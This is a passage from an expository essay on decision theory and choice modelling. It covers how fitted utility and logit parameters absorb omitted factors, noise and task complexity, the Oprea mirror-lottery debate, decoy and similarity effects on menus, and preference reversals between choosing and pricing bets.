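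All of this assumes that the larger world has utilities. Wei Dai (2019), in *Two More Decision Theory Problems for Humans*, doubts that a person's utility function covers every case. His own seems to return "I don't know" once the number of people involved is large enough. His example is Eliezer Yudkowsky's thought experiment, which weighs torture against specks of dust in the eyes of more people than anyone could count. Dai adds that the function might also return essentially random values outside the region where it gives sensible answers. Some of a person's values may not take the form of a utility function at all, if she sometimes decides by asking what an environmentalist or an academic would do.

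A fitted formula gives a value for every amount of money, including amounts the person has no view about. The square-root function that fits six safe choices in Holt and Laury's experiment assigns $4 billion about 63,000 times the utility of $1. If the person has no existing preference about $4 billion, the forecast can be right or wrong only about the answer she makes up when someone asks.

### How a slope absorbs a missing factor

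The same thing happens in ordinary regressions, where it is possible to work out exactly what the parameter picks up. Suppose commuters rate routes to work, and a researcher wants to know how the rating changes with each extra kilometre on foot. People enjoy walking in dry weather and dislike it in the rain, but nobody recorded the weather. Let x be the distance on foot, and let z be 1 on a dry day and 0 on a wet one. The true rating is

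y = a + (b + cz)x + dz + e,

where d is the effect of dry weather on every route alike and e is noise unrelated to distance or weather.

If the researcher fits a straight line to y and x, the least-squares slope in a large sample is Cov(x, y)/Var(x). When z is independent of x, the two do not covary, so the term dz contributes nothing to the slope. The interaction does contribute, because

Cov(x, zx) = E(z)E(x²) − E(x)E(z)E(x) = E(z)Var(x).

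The fitted slope is therefore b + cE(z), the basic slope plus c times the average of the missing factor.

With b = −1 and c = 2, an extra kilometre adds 1 point on a dry day and subtracts 1 on a wet day. If 80% of the days in the data were dry, the fitted slope is −1 + 2 × 0.8 = +0.6, and the researcher concludes that commuters like to walk. If only 20% were dry, the slope is −0.6, and the researcher would conclude the opposite. Neither slope matches any commuter's preference on either kind of day. A larger sample from the dry season would narrow the margin of error around +0.6 but would not move the estimate closer to −0.6.

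Differences in weather give ratings of a 1-kilometre walk a standard deviation of 0.8, compared with 2.4 for a 3-kilometre walk. A researcher who noticed that ratings spread out with distance could suspect that distance interacts with an unrecorded factor, but she would not know which one. The estimated slope has a further error if weather and distance are related. For example, if the longer walks in the data were mostly on dry days, part of the general pleasantness of dry weather (the dz term) would be mistaken for a taste for walking.

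A logit model averages probabilities instead of slopes, so the slope it implies can change with the size of the difference between options. Suppose commuters choose between two routes that differ only in walking distance, with the same slopes of +1 on dry days and −1 on wet days, and 80% of days are dry. When one route is a kilometre longer, people choose it 64% of the time, which implies a slope of 0.57 per kilometre. When it is three kilometres longer, they choose it 77% of the time, which implies a slope of 0.41. A researcher might conclude that the taste for walking fades with distance, even though the slopes for dry and wet days are constant.

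The missing factor can be as subtle as another possible outcome of the same lottery. Honda and Sun (2024), in *Non-Allais Paradox and Context-Dependent Risk Attitudes*, consider a person who will get $0 with 90% probability. For the remaining 10%, she prefers an even split between $100 and $200 to a certain $150. When the $0 becomes $90 in both lotteries, she prefers the $150. Expected utility rules out this reversal because the 90% part is the same in both lotteries, so her choice should depend only on whether u(150) exceeds the average of u(100) and u(200). Honda and Sun report reversals of this kind in an experiment. A curvature parameter fitted to lotteries that usually pay nothing therefore partly describes how people gamble when they expect to be disappointed.

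### The Lucas critique

In 1976, the economist Robert Lucas made the best-known argument of this type, against using equations fitted to past economic data to predict the effects of new policies. One of his examples was household spending. People spend most of an increase in income that they expect to last, but save most of a windfall. If an equation relates spending to income without recording which kind of increase it was, its slope will depend on the mix of the two kinds in the data.

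Suppose households spend 90 cents of each dollar of lasting income and 10 cents of each dollar of temporary income, and three quarters of past changes in income were lasting. The fitted slope is 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.7. A government using this slope would expect each household to spend $700 of a one-off $1,000 tax rebate, but each would spend only $100.

Here the forecaster herself changes the missing factor. A one-off rebate is temporary because the government made it so, whereas the weather commuters face changes regardless of what the researcher does. The equation could predict well for decades and then fail the first time anyone used it to choose a policy.

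Lucas wanted economists to estimate parameters that policies don't change, chiefly people's tastes and the available technology, and to derive behaviour from those. This helps only to the extent that the taste parameters don't themselves depend on circumstances. The r in Holt and Laury's experiment depended on the stakes, and evidence from insurance choices raises similar doubts.

The critique also doesn't show how large the error will be. If a policy reduced the lasting share of income changes from 75% to 70%, the slope would fall only from 0.70 to 0.66. A crude equation might then predict better than a theoretical model with a mistaken assumption about tastes.

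### Weak preferences or noisy choices

Logit coefficients measure preferences only relative to noise, so noisier choices can look like weaker preferences. Suppose a survey of commuters yields coefficients of −0.10 per minute of travel and −0.50 per dollar of cost, while a second survey, which people answered on a crowded platform, yields −0.05 and −0.25. Because both coefficients are halved, the more natural explanation is that the two groups have the same tastes and the second answered less carefully, not that the second cares half as much about both time and money.

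Ratios of coefficients are safer to compare, because the noise cancels. Both groups value a minute at 20 cents, or $12 an hour. But if one of two equally expensive routes is 10 minutes faster, the first model predicts that 73% of people take it and the second predicts 62%. A forecaster who carries over the value of time can still get the shares wrong if she doesn't know how noisy the new choices will be.

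In many experiments, noise also biases the estimate. A risk-neutral person chooses the safer lottery in four of the ten rows on Holt and Laury's list. Someone who flips a coin for every row chooses it five times on average, so she looks slightly risk-averse.

Inattention to a list of prices can look like a distorted view of probability. Suppose an experimenter values a lottery by asking people to choose between it and a series of sure amounts from $0 to $25. A 10% chance of $25 is worth $2.50 on average, and a 90% chance is worth $22.50. Consider a risk-neutral person who answers at random a fifth of the time, so that her random answers average $12.50. Her average value for the first lottery is 0.8 × 2.50 + 0.2 × 12.50 = $4.50, and for the second it is $20.50. An analyst using prospect theory would conclude that she treats a 10% chance as 18% and a 90% chance as 82%. Inattention alone has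 produced the theory's best-known pattern, in which people overweight small probabilities and underweight large ones.

Fitting a richer model of preferences to noisy answers can make predictions worse. In his simulations, Wilcox compared each person's fitted model with a much simpler predictor, the share of safe choices that person had made in the first 100 decisions. This share better predicted who would choose safely in the new set, even though the fitted model had the correct form. The fitted model's disadvantage grew when he replaced expected utility with a model that also required estimating probability weights.

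### Lotteries without the risk

In *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity*, Oprea (2024) tested how much of people's apparent attitude to risk comes from the difficulty of the question. He showed people sets of 100 boxes with money inside. In one set, 90 boxes held $25 and 10 held nothing. Under the lottery rule, a computer opened one box at random and paid out what it contained. Under the "mirror" rule, it opened all the boxes and paid the total divided by 100, which for this set was $22.50 for certain. The display was the same for both, so valuing them took much the same information, but the mirror carried no risk. Anyone who valued this mirror at less than $22.50 was therefore making a mistake, whatever their attitude to risk.

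The main sample was 184 people recruited online. Each valued 12 lotteries and the 12 matching mirrors on price lists, in random order. Ten lotteries offered a 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% chance of gaining or losing $25. The other two measured loss aversion as the gain needed to make up for an even chance of losing $10 or $15.

In the lotteries, Oprea found the fourfold pattern that prospect theory describes. People overvalued small chances of a gain and undervalued large ones. They paid too much to avoid small chances of a loss but gambled when the chance was large. They also showed loss aversion, wanting a possible gain 1.5 to 2 times as large as the possible loss. People gave nearly the same answers for the mirrors, where the fourfold pattern was 97% as strong and loss aversion was 80% as strong. Those who showed the patterns strongly in one task also tended to show them in the other, with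 a correlation of 0.62. Only 14% showed them in lotteries but not in mirrors.

Oprea concluded that much of what economists measure as a taste for risk comes from shortcuts that people use when something is hard to value. He also found that replacing the price lists with another standard way of eliciting values changed the answers about four times as much as removing the risk did. A parameter fitted to one kind of valuation task evidently depends a good deal on the task itself.

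Banki, Simonsohn and colleagues (2025) soon criticized the study in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity Comment*, pointing out that 75% of participants had made a mistake on the comprehension questions. The other 25% largely valued mirrors at what the mirrors actually paid and lotteries as prospect theory predicts. Participants also violated dominance (for example, by paying more for a 10% chance of $25 than for a 90% chance) five to ten times as often as people in earlier studies. The critics argued that the instructions had confused people and that some had treated the mirrors as lotteries.

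Oprea (2025), in *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, answered that the questions were meant to teach the payment rule. Participants had to correct each mistake before continuing, and their error rate on the mirror questions fell by more than half as they went. He also noted that people who made more errors showed stronger patterns in both tasks. If they had just mistaken mirrors for lotteries, their errors should have predicted odd answers only for the mirrors. Finally, he showed that the critics' result depended on using medians. Among people who made no errors, the average mirror valuation still differed from the true value in the direction of prospect theory, and behavior in the two tasks was still correlated.

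Simonsohn (2025), in *“Complexity” 2*, defended the use of medians. For most of the individual mirrors, the median was the same in all 150 resamplings of the data. The means were less representative. For the mirror of a 10% chance of $25, only 3% of participants gave a value close to the mean. Oprea, in *Reply to Data Colada 125*, responded that the median hides the direction of the mistakes, which are about three times as likely to follow prospect theory as to go against it.

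Both descriptions can be true of the same data. If 60 people out of 100 value a mirror correctly, 30 err in prospect theory's direction and 10 err in the opposite direction, the median is correct but the mean is not. The three-to-one imbalance is weaker evidence of a systematic shortcut than it appears, because random answers are lopsided too. On a scale from $0 to $25, most wrong answers for a mirror worth $2.50 are too high. In *Reply to Data Colada 124*, Oprea accepts that fairly random behaviour can produce the pattern, and says he built the mirrors to measure just this kind of behaviour. It is still disputed whether earlier lottery experiments contained as much random behaviour as his did. The high rate of dominance violations in his experiment suggests that they contained less.

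Wakker (2025) raises a different objection in *Relating Risky to Riskless Preferences, and Their Joint Irrationality*. He accepts that the patterns can appear without risk, but denies that this counts against prospect theory. Kahneman and Tversky based the theory on general facts about perception, such as how people judge brightness or temperature by comparison with what they are used to. They never claimed that the resulting choices were rational, or that the same patterns would be absent elsewhere. Much of the disagreement is over the word "preferences", which Oprea reserves for a ranking that reflects the person's welfare, while most economists use it for whatever her choices reveal. A forecaster can stay neutral on that question, but she still needs to know whether a pattern depends on the risk or the difficulty. If it depends on the difficulty, it should weaken when someone explains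 a gamble simply, and it should appear in complicated decisions that involve no risk.

In separate experiments with simple choices between two options, Ferdinand Vieider found that people treated mirrors almost exactly like lotteries, while George Wu, one of the critics, found that they did not when the instructions were clear. *When Are Decisions Improvable?* (Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test so far, with more than 4,000 participants and 74,000 decisions. In its basic risky task, people chose between a sure amount and a chance of $30. The sure amount was $1 above the lottery's average payoff in half of the tasks and $1 below it in the other half, so a risk-neutral person would take it 50% of the time. In the riskless version, the "lottery" always paid its average.

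They also looked for the common ratio effect. Expected utility implies that dividing the chances of winning in both options by five leaves preferences unchanged, but people shift towards the riskier option. In the main experiment, participants filled in tables that described what each option could pay, some after making all their choices and others just before each choice. A later experiment with 1,200 people used a display like Oprea's, and half of the participants saw reminders that the riskless tasks involved no risk.

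| Condition | Chose "safe" option, risky | Chose "safe" option, riskless | Common ratio effect, risky | Common ratio effect, riskless |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Tables after all choices | 76% | 64% | 17 points | 14 points |
| Tables before each choice | 74% | 55% | 15 points | 6 points |
| Oprea-style display | 78% | 60% | 14 points | 4 points |
| Oprea-style display with reminders | 76% | 53% | 10 points | 2 points |

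When participants had reason to notice that a task was riskless, they mostly stopped treating it as risky, but their caution in the risky tasks hardly changed. In tables they filled in before choosing, some participants wrongly described a riskless task as risky. They took the "safe" option 71% of the time, against 53% for the others. In the risky tasks, people who described the options correctly were more cautious than people who got them wrong (75% against 67%), so misunderstanding seems unlikely to be the main source of their caution.

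Even with the reminders, participants still chose the smaller payment in 27% of the riskless tasks, but these mistakes no longer favoured the "safe" option by much. Such errors mostly add noise to a fitted model, whereas confusion about the risk would have shifted the estimate of risk aversion.

Bernheim and colleagues studied caution over small stakes and the common ratio effect, mostly with choices between two options. They did not repeat Oprea's valuations of gains and losses on price lists, so their results do not show how much of the fourfold pattern comes from that method. A forecaster can reasonably treat people's caution about small gambles as a response to risk, but has less reason to trust a probability-weighting curve from one set of price lists, at least until another method produces a similar curve for the same people.

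## When value depends on the other options or on how the question is put

An option can influence people even if they reject it. A $1,600 bike may look cheap next to a $2,400 one, even to a customer who would never buy the more expensive bike. The logit model can't represent this effect because it makes the odds of choosing one option over another independent of the other options available. Other random utility models allow some effects of adding an option but not others, so experiments that add one can show which models are wrong. How the question is asked also matters. People often choose one bet over another and then put a higher price on the bet they turned down.

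### Three effects of adding an option

Suppose a shop sells two bikes that differ only in price and weight. Bike A costs $800 and weighs 13 kg, while bike B costs $1,600 and weighs 10 kg. Half the customers choose each. The shop then adds a third bike.

| Added bike | How it compares | Name of the effect | What happens to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,650, 9.8 kg | Nearly the same as B | Similarity | Loses ground to A |
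| $1,700, 11 kg | Worse than B on both counts, but lighter than A | Attraction | Gains ground on A |
| $2,400, 7 kg | Makes B the middle option | Compromise | Gains ground on A |

One option dominates another if it is at least as good on every attribute and better on at least one. Bike B dominates the $1,700 bike, but bike A does not, because A is heavier. Researchers call the $1,700 bike a decoy, B its target and A the competitor. Hardly anyone buys the decoy, but it can make B look better.

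*An Illustrated Guide to Context Effects*, by Davis-Stober, Marley and colleagues, distinguishes two ways an option can gain ground. Suppose that after the shop adds a bike, 48% of customers choose B, 40% choose A and 12% choose the new one. B's share of the customers who choose A or B has risen from 50% to 55%, although fewer people buy B than before. This is a weak effect. In a strong effect, B's share of all customers rises above its original 50%. Strong effects contradict many more models than weak ones do.

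The three effects can also work in opposite directions. The $1,700 decoy resembles B, so a forecaster relying on the similarity effect would expect fewer people to choose B, while one relying on the attraction effect would expect more. Knowing only that a new product is similar to an old one is therefore not enough to predict whether more or fewer people will choose the old one.

### The red bus and the blue bus

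Debreu described the similarity problem in 1960, and McFadden later gave the best-known example. Travellers split evenly between driving and taking a red bus. The bus company then adds a blue bus with the same route, fare and timetable. In a logit model, all three options have the same systematic value, so each gets a third of the travellers, and the car's share falls from a half to a third. It is more plausible that the car keeps its half and each bus gets a quarter. The odds of car against red bus then go from 1:1 to 2:1, which violates independence of irrelevant alternatives.

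This violation can occur even if nobody's preferences depend on the menu. If half the travellers always drive, and the other half always take a bus and don't care about its colour, the car's share is a half and each bus's share is a quarter. The logit model gets these shares wrong because it treats the random terms of the two buses as independent, when a person who dislikes one bus for some unrecorded reason almost certainly dislikes the other.

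Letting the random terms of the two buses be correlated solves the problem. In the nested logit model, which does this with one extra parameter λ, the car's share in this example is

P(car) = 1/(1 + 2^λ).

At λ = 1 the two buses' terms are independent and the car gets a third. At λ = 0.5 their correlation is 0.75 and the car gets 41%. As λ approaches zero, the correlation approaches 1 and the car's share approaches a half. The psychologist Amos Tversky proposed another solution, elimination by aspects, in which a person picks a feature at random, discards the options that lack it, and repeats. It also produces the similarity effect, and its choice probabilities fit a random utility model.

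The forecaster still has to find λ. She can't estimate it from the years when travellers had only the car and the red bus, because every λ fits those data equally well. Her forecast of the car's share can therefore be anything from a third to a half, depending on how similar she judges the buses to be. Similarity is easy to judge when the buses differ only in colour, but harder when the new option is a tram or a shared taxi.

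Violations of independence may be common even when no one has deliberately added a near-duplicate option. *Measuring IIA Violations in Similarity Choices with Bayesian Models* (2025) reports surveys in which people picked the item most similar to a given one. Violations were as prominent in randomly generated questions as in questions written to provoke them, and differences between people did not explain the violations. However, people were judging similarity, and preferences may behave differently.

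### Why random utility models rule out a strong attraction effect

Regularity is the condition that adding an option to a menu never raises the probability of choosing any option already on it. Every random utility model satisfies this condition.

Let A be a menu, B a larger menu that contains everything in A, and x an option in A. On any given occasion, the random terms take particular values, so each option has a definite utility. If x has the highest utility in B, it also has the highest utility in A, because every rival in A is also in B. The occasions on which the person picks x from B are therefore a subset of those on which she would pick x from A. A subset cannot have a higher probability than the set that contains it, so

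P(x chosen from B) ≤ P(x chosen from A).

The proof requires only that utilities have the same distribution whichever menu the person faces, so it holds whatever the shape of the random terms and however they correlate. It covers logit, nested logit and models in which tastes vary from person to person. If a decoy raises the target's share of all choices, no model in the class can fit, however much data is used to estimate it. *A Conditional Probability Hierarchy for Stochastic Choice* (2026) represents the attraction effect as a mixture of simpler choice rules, but only by giving some rules negative weights, so the weights cannot be the proportions of people who follow each rule.

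Violating regularity can be reasonable. Huber, Payne and Puto (1982), in *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives*, repeat an example about a woman in a small town who is choosing between two hats. If the shop has a second copy of one hat, a neighbour might buy it, so she becomes more likely to choose the other. They also mention diners who avoid the most expensive dish. Adding a more expensive dish makes the previous one acceptable to them. The economist Amartya Sen gave similar examples of reasonable people whose preferences depend on the available options. In all these cases, the available options affect something the person cares about. The attraction effect is more puzzling because adding a dominated bike seems to change nothing the person cares about.

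### The original decoy experiment

Huber, Payne and Puto asked 153 business students to choose among cars, restaurants, beers, lotteries, camera film and television sets, each described by two attributes. One beer cost $1.80 for a six-pack and had a quality rating of 50 out of 100. Another cost $2.60 and was rated 70. A decoy for the first beer also cost $1.80 but was rated only 40.

Adding a decoy raised the target's share by 9.2 percentage points on average, and the share rose in 18 of the 24 comparisons between groups of students. For example, one car's share rose from 44% without a decoy to 66% with one. The average gain was 16 points for televisions but 2 for lotteries. The individual figures are imprecise because each group that saw a decoy had fewer than 45 students. For beer, they ranged from a gain of 20 points to a loss of 8.

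Decoys that were worse than the target on its weak attribute, like the beer with a rating of 40, added 13 points to the target's share. Decoys that were worse only on its strong attribute, such as a beer with the target's rating of 50 but a price of $2.20, added 4. When 93 of the students repeated the task two weeks later without the decoys, the target's share fell from 56% to 53%. Huber and colleagues thought this difference was smaller because many students repeated their earlier answers.

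The decoy drew only about 2% of choices in the repeated task, so substitution did little to hide the effect. An ordinary new product takes customers from existing ones, and this loss can outweigh any gain from making the target look better. Earlier tests had mostly left out dominated options, which may be why they had not found violations of regularity.

### Tversky and Simonson's model

Tversky and Simonson (1993), in *Context-Dependent Preferences*, proposed a model that keeps values for attributes but lets the menu affect the total in two ways. The background context, meaning options the person has met before, changes the weights on the attributes. The local context, meaning the options now on offer, adds a set of pairwise comparisons. For two attributes, the value of option x in menu S is

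V(x, S) = β₁v₁(x₁) + β₂v₂(x₂) + θ × [sum of R(x, y) over the other options y in S],

where β₁ and β₂ are the weights and θ is the importance of the comparisons. R(x, y) is x's advantage over y divided by the sum of its advantage and its disadvantage. A disadvantage counts for more than an advantage of the same size, and increasingly so as it grows. If θ is zero and the weights are fixed, the model reduces to additive utility.

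For example, suppose bike A scores 6 for cheapness and 2 for lightness, while bike B scores 2 and 6. Both weights and θ are 1, and a bike's disadvantage on an attribute is the square of its shortfall. Each bike has an additive value of 8. Each is 4 points ahead on one attribute and 4 points behind on the other, so R is 4/(4 + 16) = 0.2 for both, and they tie at 8 + 0.2 = 8.2.

Adding a decoy that scores 1 on price and 5 on weight breaks the tie, even though nobody wants the decoy. B has an advantage over it and no disadvantage, so R(B, decoy) = 1. A is 5 points better on price but 3 points worse on weight, so R(A, decoy) = 5/(5 + 9) = 0.36. B's total becomes 9.2 and A's becomes 8.56.

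The same rule produces a compromise effect. If three bikes score (6, 2), (4, 4) and (2, 6), the middle one has only small disadvantages against its neighbours and totals 8.67. Each extreme has a large disadvantage against the other extreme and totals 8.53. But the rule handles the similarity effect badly. If the new bike is a near-copy of B that scores 1 and 7, B's total rises to 8.7 and A's only to 8.37, although B should become less attractive relative to A. The similarity effect needs a separate explanation, such as the correlated random terms in the bus example.

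Background context affects choices through what Simonson and Tversky called trade-off contrast. *The Limits of Attraction* (Frederick, Lee and Baskin, 2014) illustrates this with three cars. Each extra mile per gallon costs $1,000 between the first and second cars and $7,000 between the second and third, so the second looks like good value by comparison. Seeing such prices last week could still affect how much a customer will pay for fuel efficiency today. In the bike example, changing the weights on cheapness and lightness from 1 each to 0.9 and 1.1 gives B an additive value of 8.4 and A a value of 7.6, although the same two bikes are on offer.

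The model can therefore explain choices that no random utility model with fixed utilities can, but a forecaster needs more information to use it: the whole menu, which earlier menus the person remembers, and how those memories change the weights. She cannot identify θ from observations of a single menu.

### Decoys among realistic products

Dozens of experiments found attraction effects, but most described products with a pair of numbers. Frederick and colleagues ran 19 studies in which people could taste, see or otherwise judge at least one attribute without a number, and found no attraction effect in any. In one, people tasted cherry and grape Kool-Aid. When the choice also included a watery version of the grape drink, the share choosing normal grape fell from 53% to 39%.

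They then compared numbers and pictures directly. They gave a gamble's chance of winning as a percentage or as the shaded part of a wheel, and a television's picture quality as a rating or a sample image. The table gives the share of people who chose the target.

| Products | Numbers, no decoy | Numbers, decoy | Pictures, no decoy | Pictures, decoy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gambles, first study | 14% | 28% | 24% | 26% |
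| Gambles, second study | 21% | 37% | 34% | 35% |
| Televisions | 33% | 57% | 53% | 35% |

A repeat of the television study with about 4,000 web users again found an attraction effect with numbers but not with images. However, many participants chose the decoy, probably because they were answering at random. Frederick and colleagues also failed to reproduce earlier attraction effects with less stylised products, and questioned whether the effect had any practical importance.

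Huber, Payne and Puto replied in 2014 that the effect occurs only when people are close to indifferent between the target and the competitor, notice that the target dominates the decoy, and don't find the decoy so bad that they ignore it. Many of the realistic products failed at least one of these conditions. Someone who strongly prefers cherry to grape will choose cherry with or without a watery grape drink. This is a fair objection to treating every null result as a failed replication, but it also narrows the claim, because shoppers often have a clear favourite.

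Trendl, Stewart and Mullett (2020), in *A Zero Attraction Effect in Naturalistic Choice*, tested the reply by having people choose among films they knew by title. They designed the choices to meet the conditions Huber, Payne and Puto had listed, and still found an effect of almost exactly zero. But the effect can occur with pictures. According to *Preferential attraction effects with visual stimuli* (2023), decoys attract people to the target when a visual attribute differs in quantity, and repel them when it differs in kind.

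*A registered report on presentation factors that influence the attraction effect* (Hasan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes the largest recent experiment, in which 2,293 people chose among apartments, laptops, paper towels and other goods. The researchers fixed their methods in advance. They varied whether people saw numbers or bar graphs, whether the options were in rows or columns, and the order of the options. People favoured the target significantly in 23 of the 24 combinations, in many cases choosing it about 1.5 times as often as the competitor. The effect was weaker with bar graphs and when the competitor stood between the target and the decoy. It was also weaker for the new products than for two taken from an earlier experiment that had found strong effects. Bar graphs still display exact quantities, so these results don't contradict the null results with films and drinks.

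Hasan and colleagues measured a weak form of the effect, the target's share of choices between the target and the competitor. But each product took a turn as the target, which allows a rough check of regularity. Without a decoy, the two products' shares must average 50%, so regularity implies that the target's share of all choices can't average more than 50% over the two turns. If the target gets 60% of the choices that don't go to the decoy, its share of all choices exceeds 50% as long as fewer than one person in six picks the decoy. In earlier studies, only 5 to 10% did, so a violation is likely in the conditions where the target got about 60% of the non-decoy choices.

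Across the literature, the evidence against regularity is weaker. *Where are the context effects?* combines 23 papers with 29,538 observations. The attraction and compromise effects changed relative shares reliably but absolute shares only weakly. Davis-Stober and colleagues also cite an experiment in which William McCausland and others tested all the conditions that random utility implies and found strong evidence against the model for only 4 of 141 participants. So there is good reason to reject the logit model's independence condition, but random utility models in general may be adequate for menus without an obvious decoy.

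### Menus outside the laboratory

Lang (2026) reviewed 460 tests of 15 menu effects in marketing journals in *Context effects in consumer decision-making*. The tests had become more realistic over the years, but their realism was still low, mainly because participants seldom had to pay for what they chose. The attraction and compromise effects had the best support in realistic settings.

Devine, Goulding and colleagues (2025), in *How decoy options ferment choice biases in real-world consumer decision-making*, looked for decoy effects in 3.6 million wine purchases at a British grocery chain. They compared 20 pairs of popular wines, each with one cheaper wine and one that drinkers rated higher. When one wine in a pair was both cheaper and better rated than the average of the other wines in the shop, the balance between the two shifted in the direction of the attraction effect, but only by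 about 1%. People who often bought wine showed little or no effect.

The records listed purchases but not what was on the shelf, so Devine and colleagues inferred each menu from the wines bought in the same shop on the same day. This method misses bottles that nobody buys, which are the purest decoys. Shops with different selections may also have customers with different tastes. In a field experiment with an online flight-booking service, Ismaël Rafai and colleagues (2022) found no attraction effect among recommended flights.

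The other options may also affect a choice when none of them is a decoy. Otto, Devine and colleagues, in *Context-dependent choice and evaluation in real-world consumer behavior*, studied 4.2 million restaurant ratings on Yelp. People chose the top-rated restaurant less often when the average rating of the alternatives was higher. This pattern fits a model in which people judge each option relative to the average of the set. A model with fixed utilities and random terms might also explain it. Ratings can't exceed five stars, so when the average is high, the restaurants tend to have similar ratings, and small unrecorded differences can decide the choice.

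### Whether fragile effects help or hurt the argument

If decoys change wine purchases by only 1%, someone forecasting wine sales can ignore them. This counts against the argument that context makes simple models unreliable, at least for this kind of context and this kind of purchase. A model with fixed utilities predicts that decoys do nothing, so a null result on its own favours that simpler model. Menu effects could still be absent from shops because they themselves depend on context, but their absence alone isn't evidence for that explanation.

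The effect of a decoy can depend on how the options are displayed. In the first gamble study by Frederick and colleagues, a decoy doubled the target option's share of choices when people saw the probabilities as percentages, but hardly changed it when they saw them as wheels. Adding a decoy term to a model fitted to the percentage data would improve its predictions for percentages and worsen them for wheels.

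The same table shows a larger problem for forecasters: the display changed people's choices even without a decoy. With only two gambles, 14% chose the risky one when they saw percentages and 24% when they saw wheels. In the second gamble study the figures were 21% and 34%, and for televisions the target's share rose from 33% to 53%. These shifts were about as large as those from adding a decoy. Part of the difference for televisions may be because people disagreed with the average rating once they saw the image, but that explanation doesn't apply to the gambles, where the wheels and percentages showed the same chance of winning.

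Layout may matter too, though the evidence is inconsistent. Spektor, Bhatia and Gluth's *The elusiveness of context effects in decision making* reviews experiments in which tables with one option per row produced attraction and compromise effects. Showing the same options in columns weakened the attraction effect and reversed the compromise effect. Hasan and colleagues tested the two layouts with many more people and found no difference in the attraction effect. Claims that an effect depends on context therefore need replication as much as the effect itself does.

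One possible explanation is that people learn when a comparison is useful. *Probabilistic functionalism as a limiting condition for robustness* finds that the attraction effect appears in proportion to how well the manipulated characteristic predicts the outcome people care about. If this holds up, forecasters could estimate where decoys will work without testing each product. They could also train a flexible model, such as a neural network, to learn menu effects from data that include the relevant menus.

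### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

How a question is asked can reverse a preference even when the options stay the same. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott tested this in 1979 with bets that included two worth about $3.85 each on average. The safer one offers a 35/36 chance of winning $4 and a 1/36 chance of losing $1. The long shot offers an 11/36 chance of winning $16 and a 25/36 chance of losing $1.50. Many people choose the safer bet but ask for more money to sell the long shot.

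The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic reported this pattern in 1971. In their first experiment, 127 of 173 people (73%) put a higher price on the long shot every time they had chosen the safer bet. The opposite reversal was rare, and 144 people never made it. If the reversals were careless mistakes, the two kinds should have occurred at more similar rates.

Grether and Plott suspected that the result came from poor incentives or some other flaw in the psychologists' methods, and designed their experiments to eliminate it, but it persisted. When people who received a fixed payment chose the safer bet, they put a higher price on the long shot 56% of the time. When their earnings depended on their answers, they did so 70% of the time. People who chose the long shot put a higher price on the safer bet only 10% of the time with a fixed payment and 13% of the time when their earnings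 depended on their answers.

No utility function over the bets can produce such a reversal if the price a person puts on a bet is the certain amount she considers exactly as good. Suppose she prices the long shot at $4.50 and the safer bet at $3.75. She prefers more money to less, so by transitivity she should choose the long shot. If she chooses the safer bet, either her preferences are not transitive or her stated prices are not the amounts she would accept in place of the bets in a straight choice.

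Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman separated these explanations in 1990 by adding to the choices a sure amount, such as $4, that lay between the two prices. Someone who prices the long shot at $4.50 but chooses $4 over it has overpriced it relative to her own choices. Someone who prefers the long shot to $4, $4 to the safer bet, and the safer bet to the long shot has intransitive preferences. Only about 10% of the reversals they analysed were intransitive. Nearly two thirds came only from overpricing the long shot, and most of the rest involved underpricing the safer bet, with or without overpricing the long shot.

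Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman also answered an objection to how Grether and Plott had paid people. In that procedure, the experimenter draws a random offer, and the participant sells the bet if the offer is at least her stated price. Several economists showed that stating her true value is her best strategy only if she satisfies the independence axiom, which many people violate. Tversky and his colleagues used payments that depended only on which bet a person had chosen or priced higher, and the reversals remained.

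People probably overprice the bet because being asked for a price makes them focus on the money. They may start from the $16 prize and not adjust downwards far enough. When they choose between the bets, they don't have to name a price, and they give more weight to the high chance of winning.

A fitted model reproduces whichever pattern is in its data. If we ignore the small losses and use the power formula with risk parameter r, the two bets are equally good when r is about 0.17. A person who chooses the safer bet must have an r above 0.17, and a person who prices the long shot higher must have an r below it. If someone does both, she would appear more cautious to an analyst who sees only her choices than to one who sees only her prices. Each analyst could predict more answers of the same kind, but would make systematic errors about the other kind.

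### Preferences that people construct when asked

Many psychologists conclude from such results that people often have no stored value to report, and instead construct a preference when someone asks for one, using different methods for different questions. A person choosing between options may look for a reason to reject one, but start from a dollar amount and adjust it when asked for a price. Spektor and colleagues take the same view of menu effects, and argue that theories should explain how people represent the options before comparing them.

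This doesn't make preferences arbitrary. The reversals between choices and prices go in a predictable direction, and almost everyone would choose $10 over $5 however the experimenter asked. Preference construction matters most when options are unfamiliar or hard to compare. Frequent wine buyers may have responded so little to decoys because they could remember which wines they liked.

Plott later defended a different view, that people do have stable underlying preferences but need practice and feedback to discover them. James Cox and Grether found some evidence for this. When people priced bets in repeated auctions, their bids became broadly consistent with their choices after about five rounds. If Plott is right, a survey answer from someone who has never considered the question would be a poor measure of a preference that experience could reveal.

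But practice may also create preferences rather than reveal ones people already had. Graham Loomes, Chris Starmer and Robert Sugden found in 2003 that people's bids in repeated markets tend to move towards the prices they have just seen. If so, two groups that begin with the same tastes could settle on different values because their first few auctions ended at different prices. A forecaster would then need to know the market's history as well as the participants' tastes.

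Either view gives her a reason to ask about preferences in the same form as the decision she wants to predict. An insurer that wants to predict which policies people will buy should fit its model to choices between policies if it can. Stated prices may be cheaper to collect and more precise, since each one gives a number instead of a yes or no, but that precision helps little if people weigh the options differently when they name a price.

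## Whether redescribing the options rescues the utility function

People who choose the safer bet but put a higher price on the long shot have no consistent ranking of the two bets. A defender of utility functions can reply that "the long shot" is too coarse a description. Perhaps selling a bet and choosing a bet are different options, just as lemonade in hot weather and lemonade in cold weather are. On this view, context dependence shows only that an analyst has lumped together things the person treats differently. Philosophers use the word "individuation" for deciding which differences make two options distinct. Finer individuation makes sense of some well-known puzzles, but it can also make any behaviour look consistent, and then it doesn't help predict what people will do.

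### The diner and the polite guest

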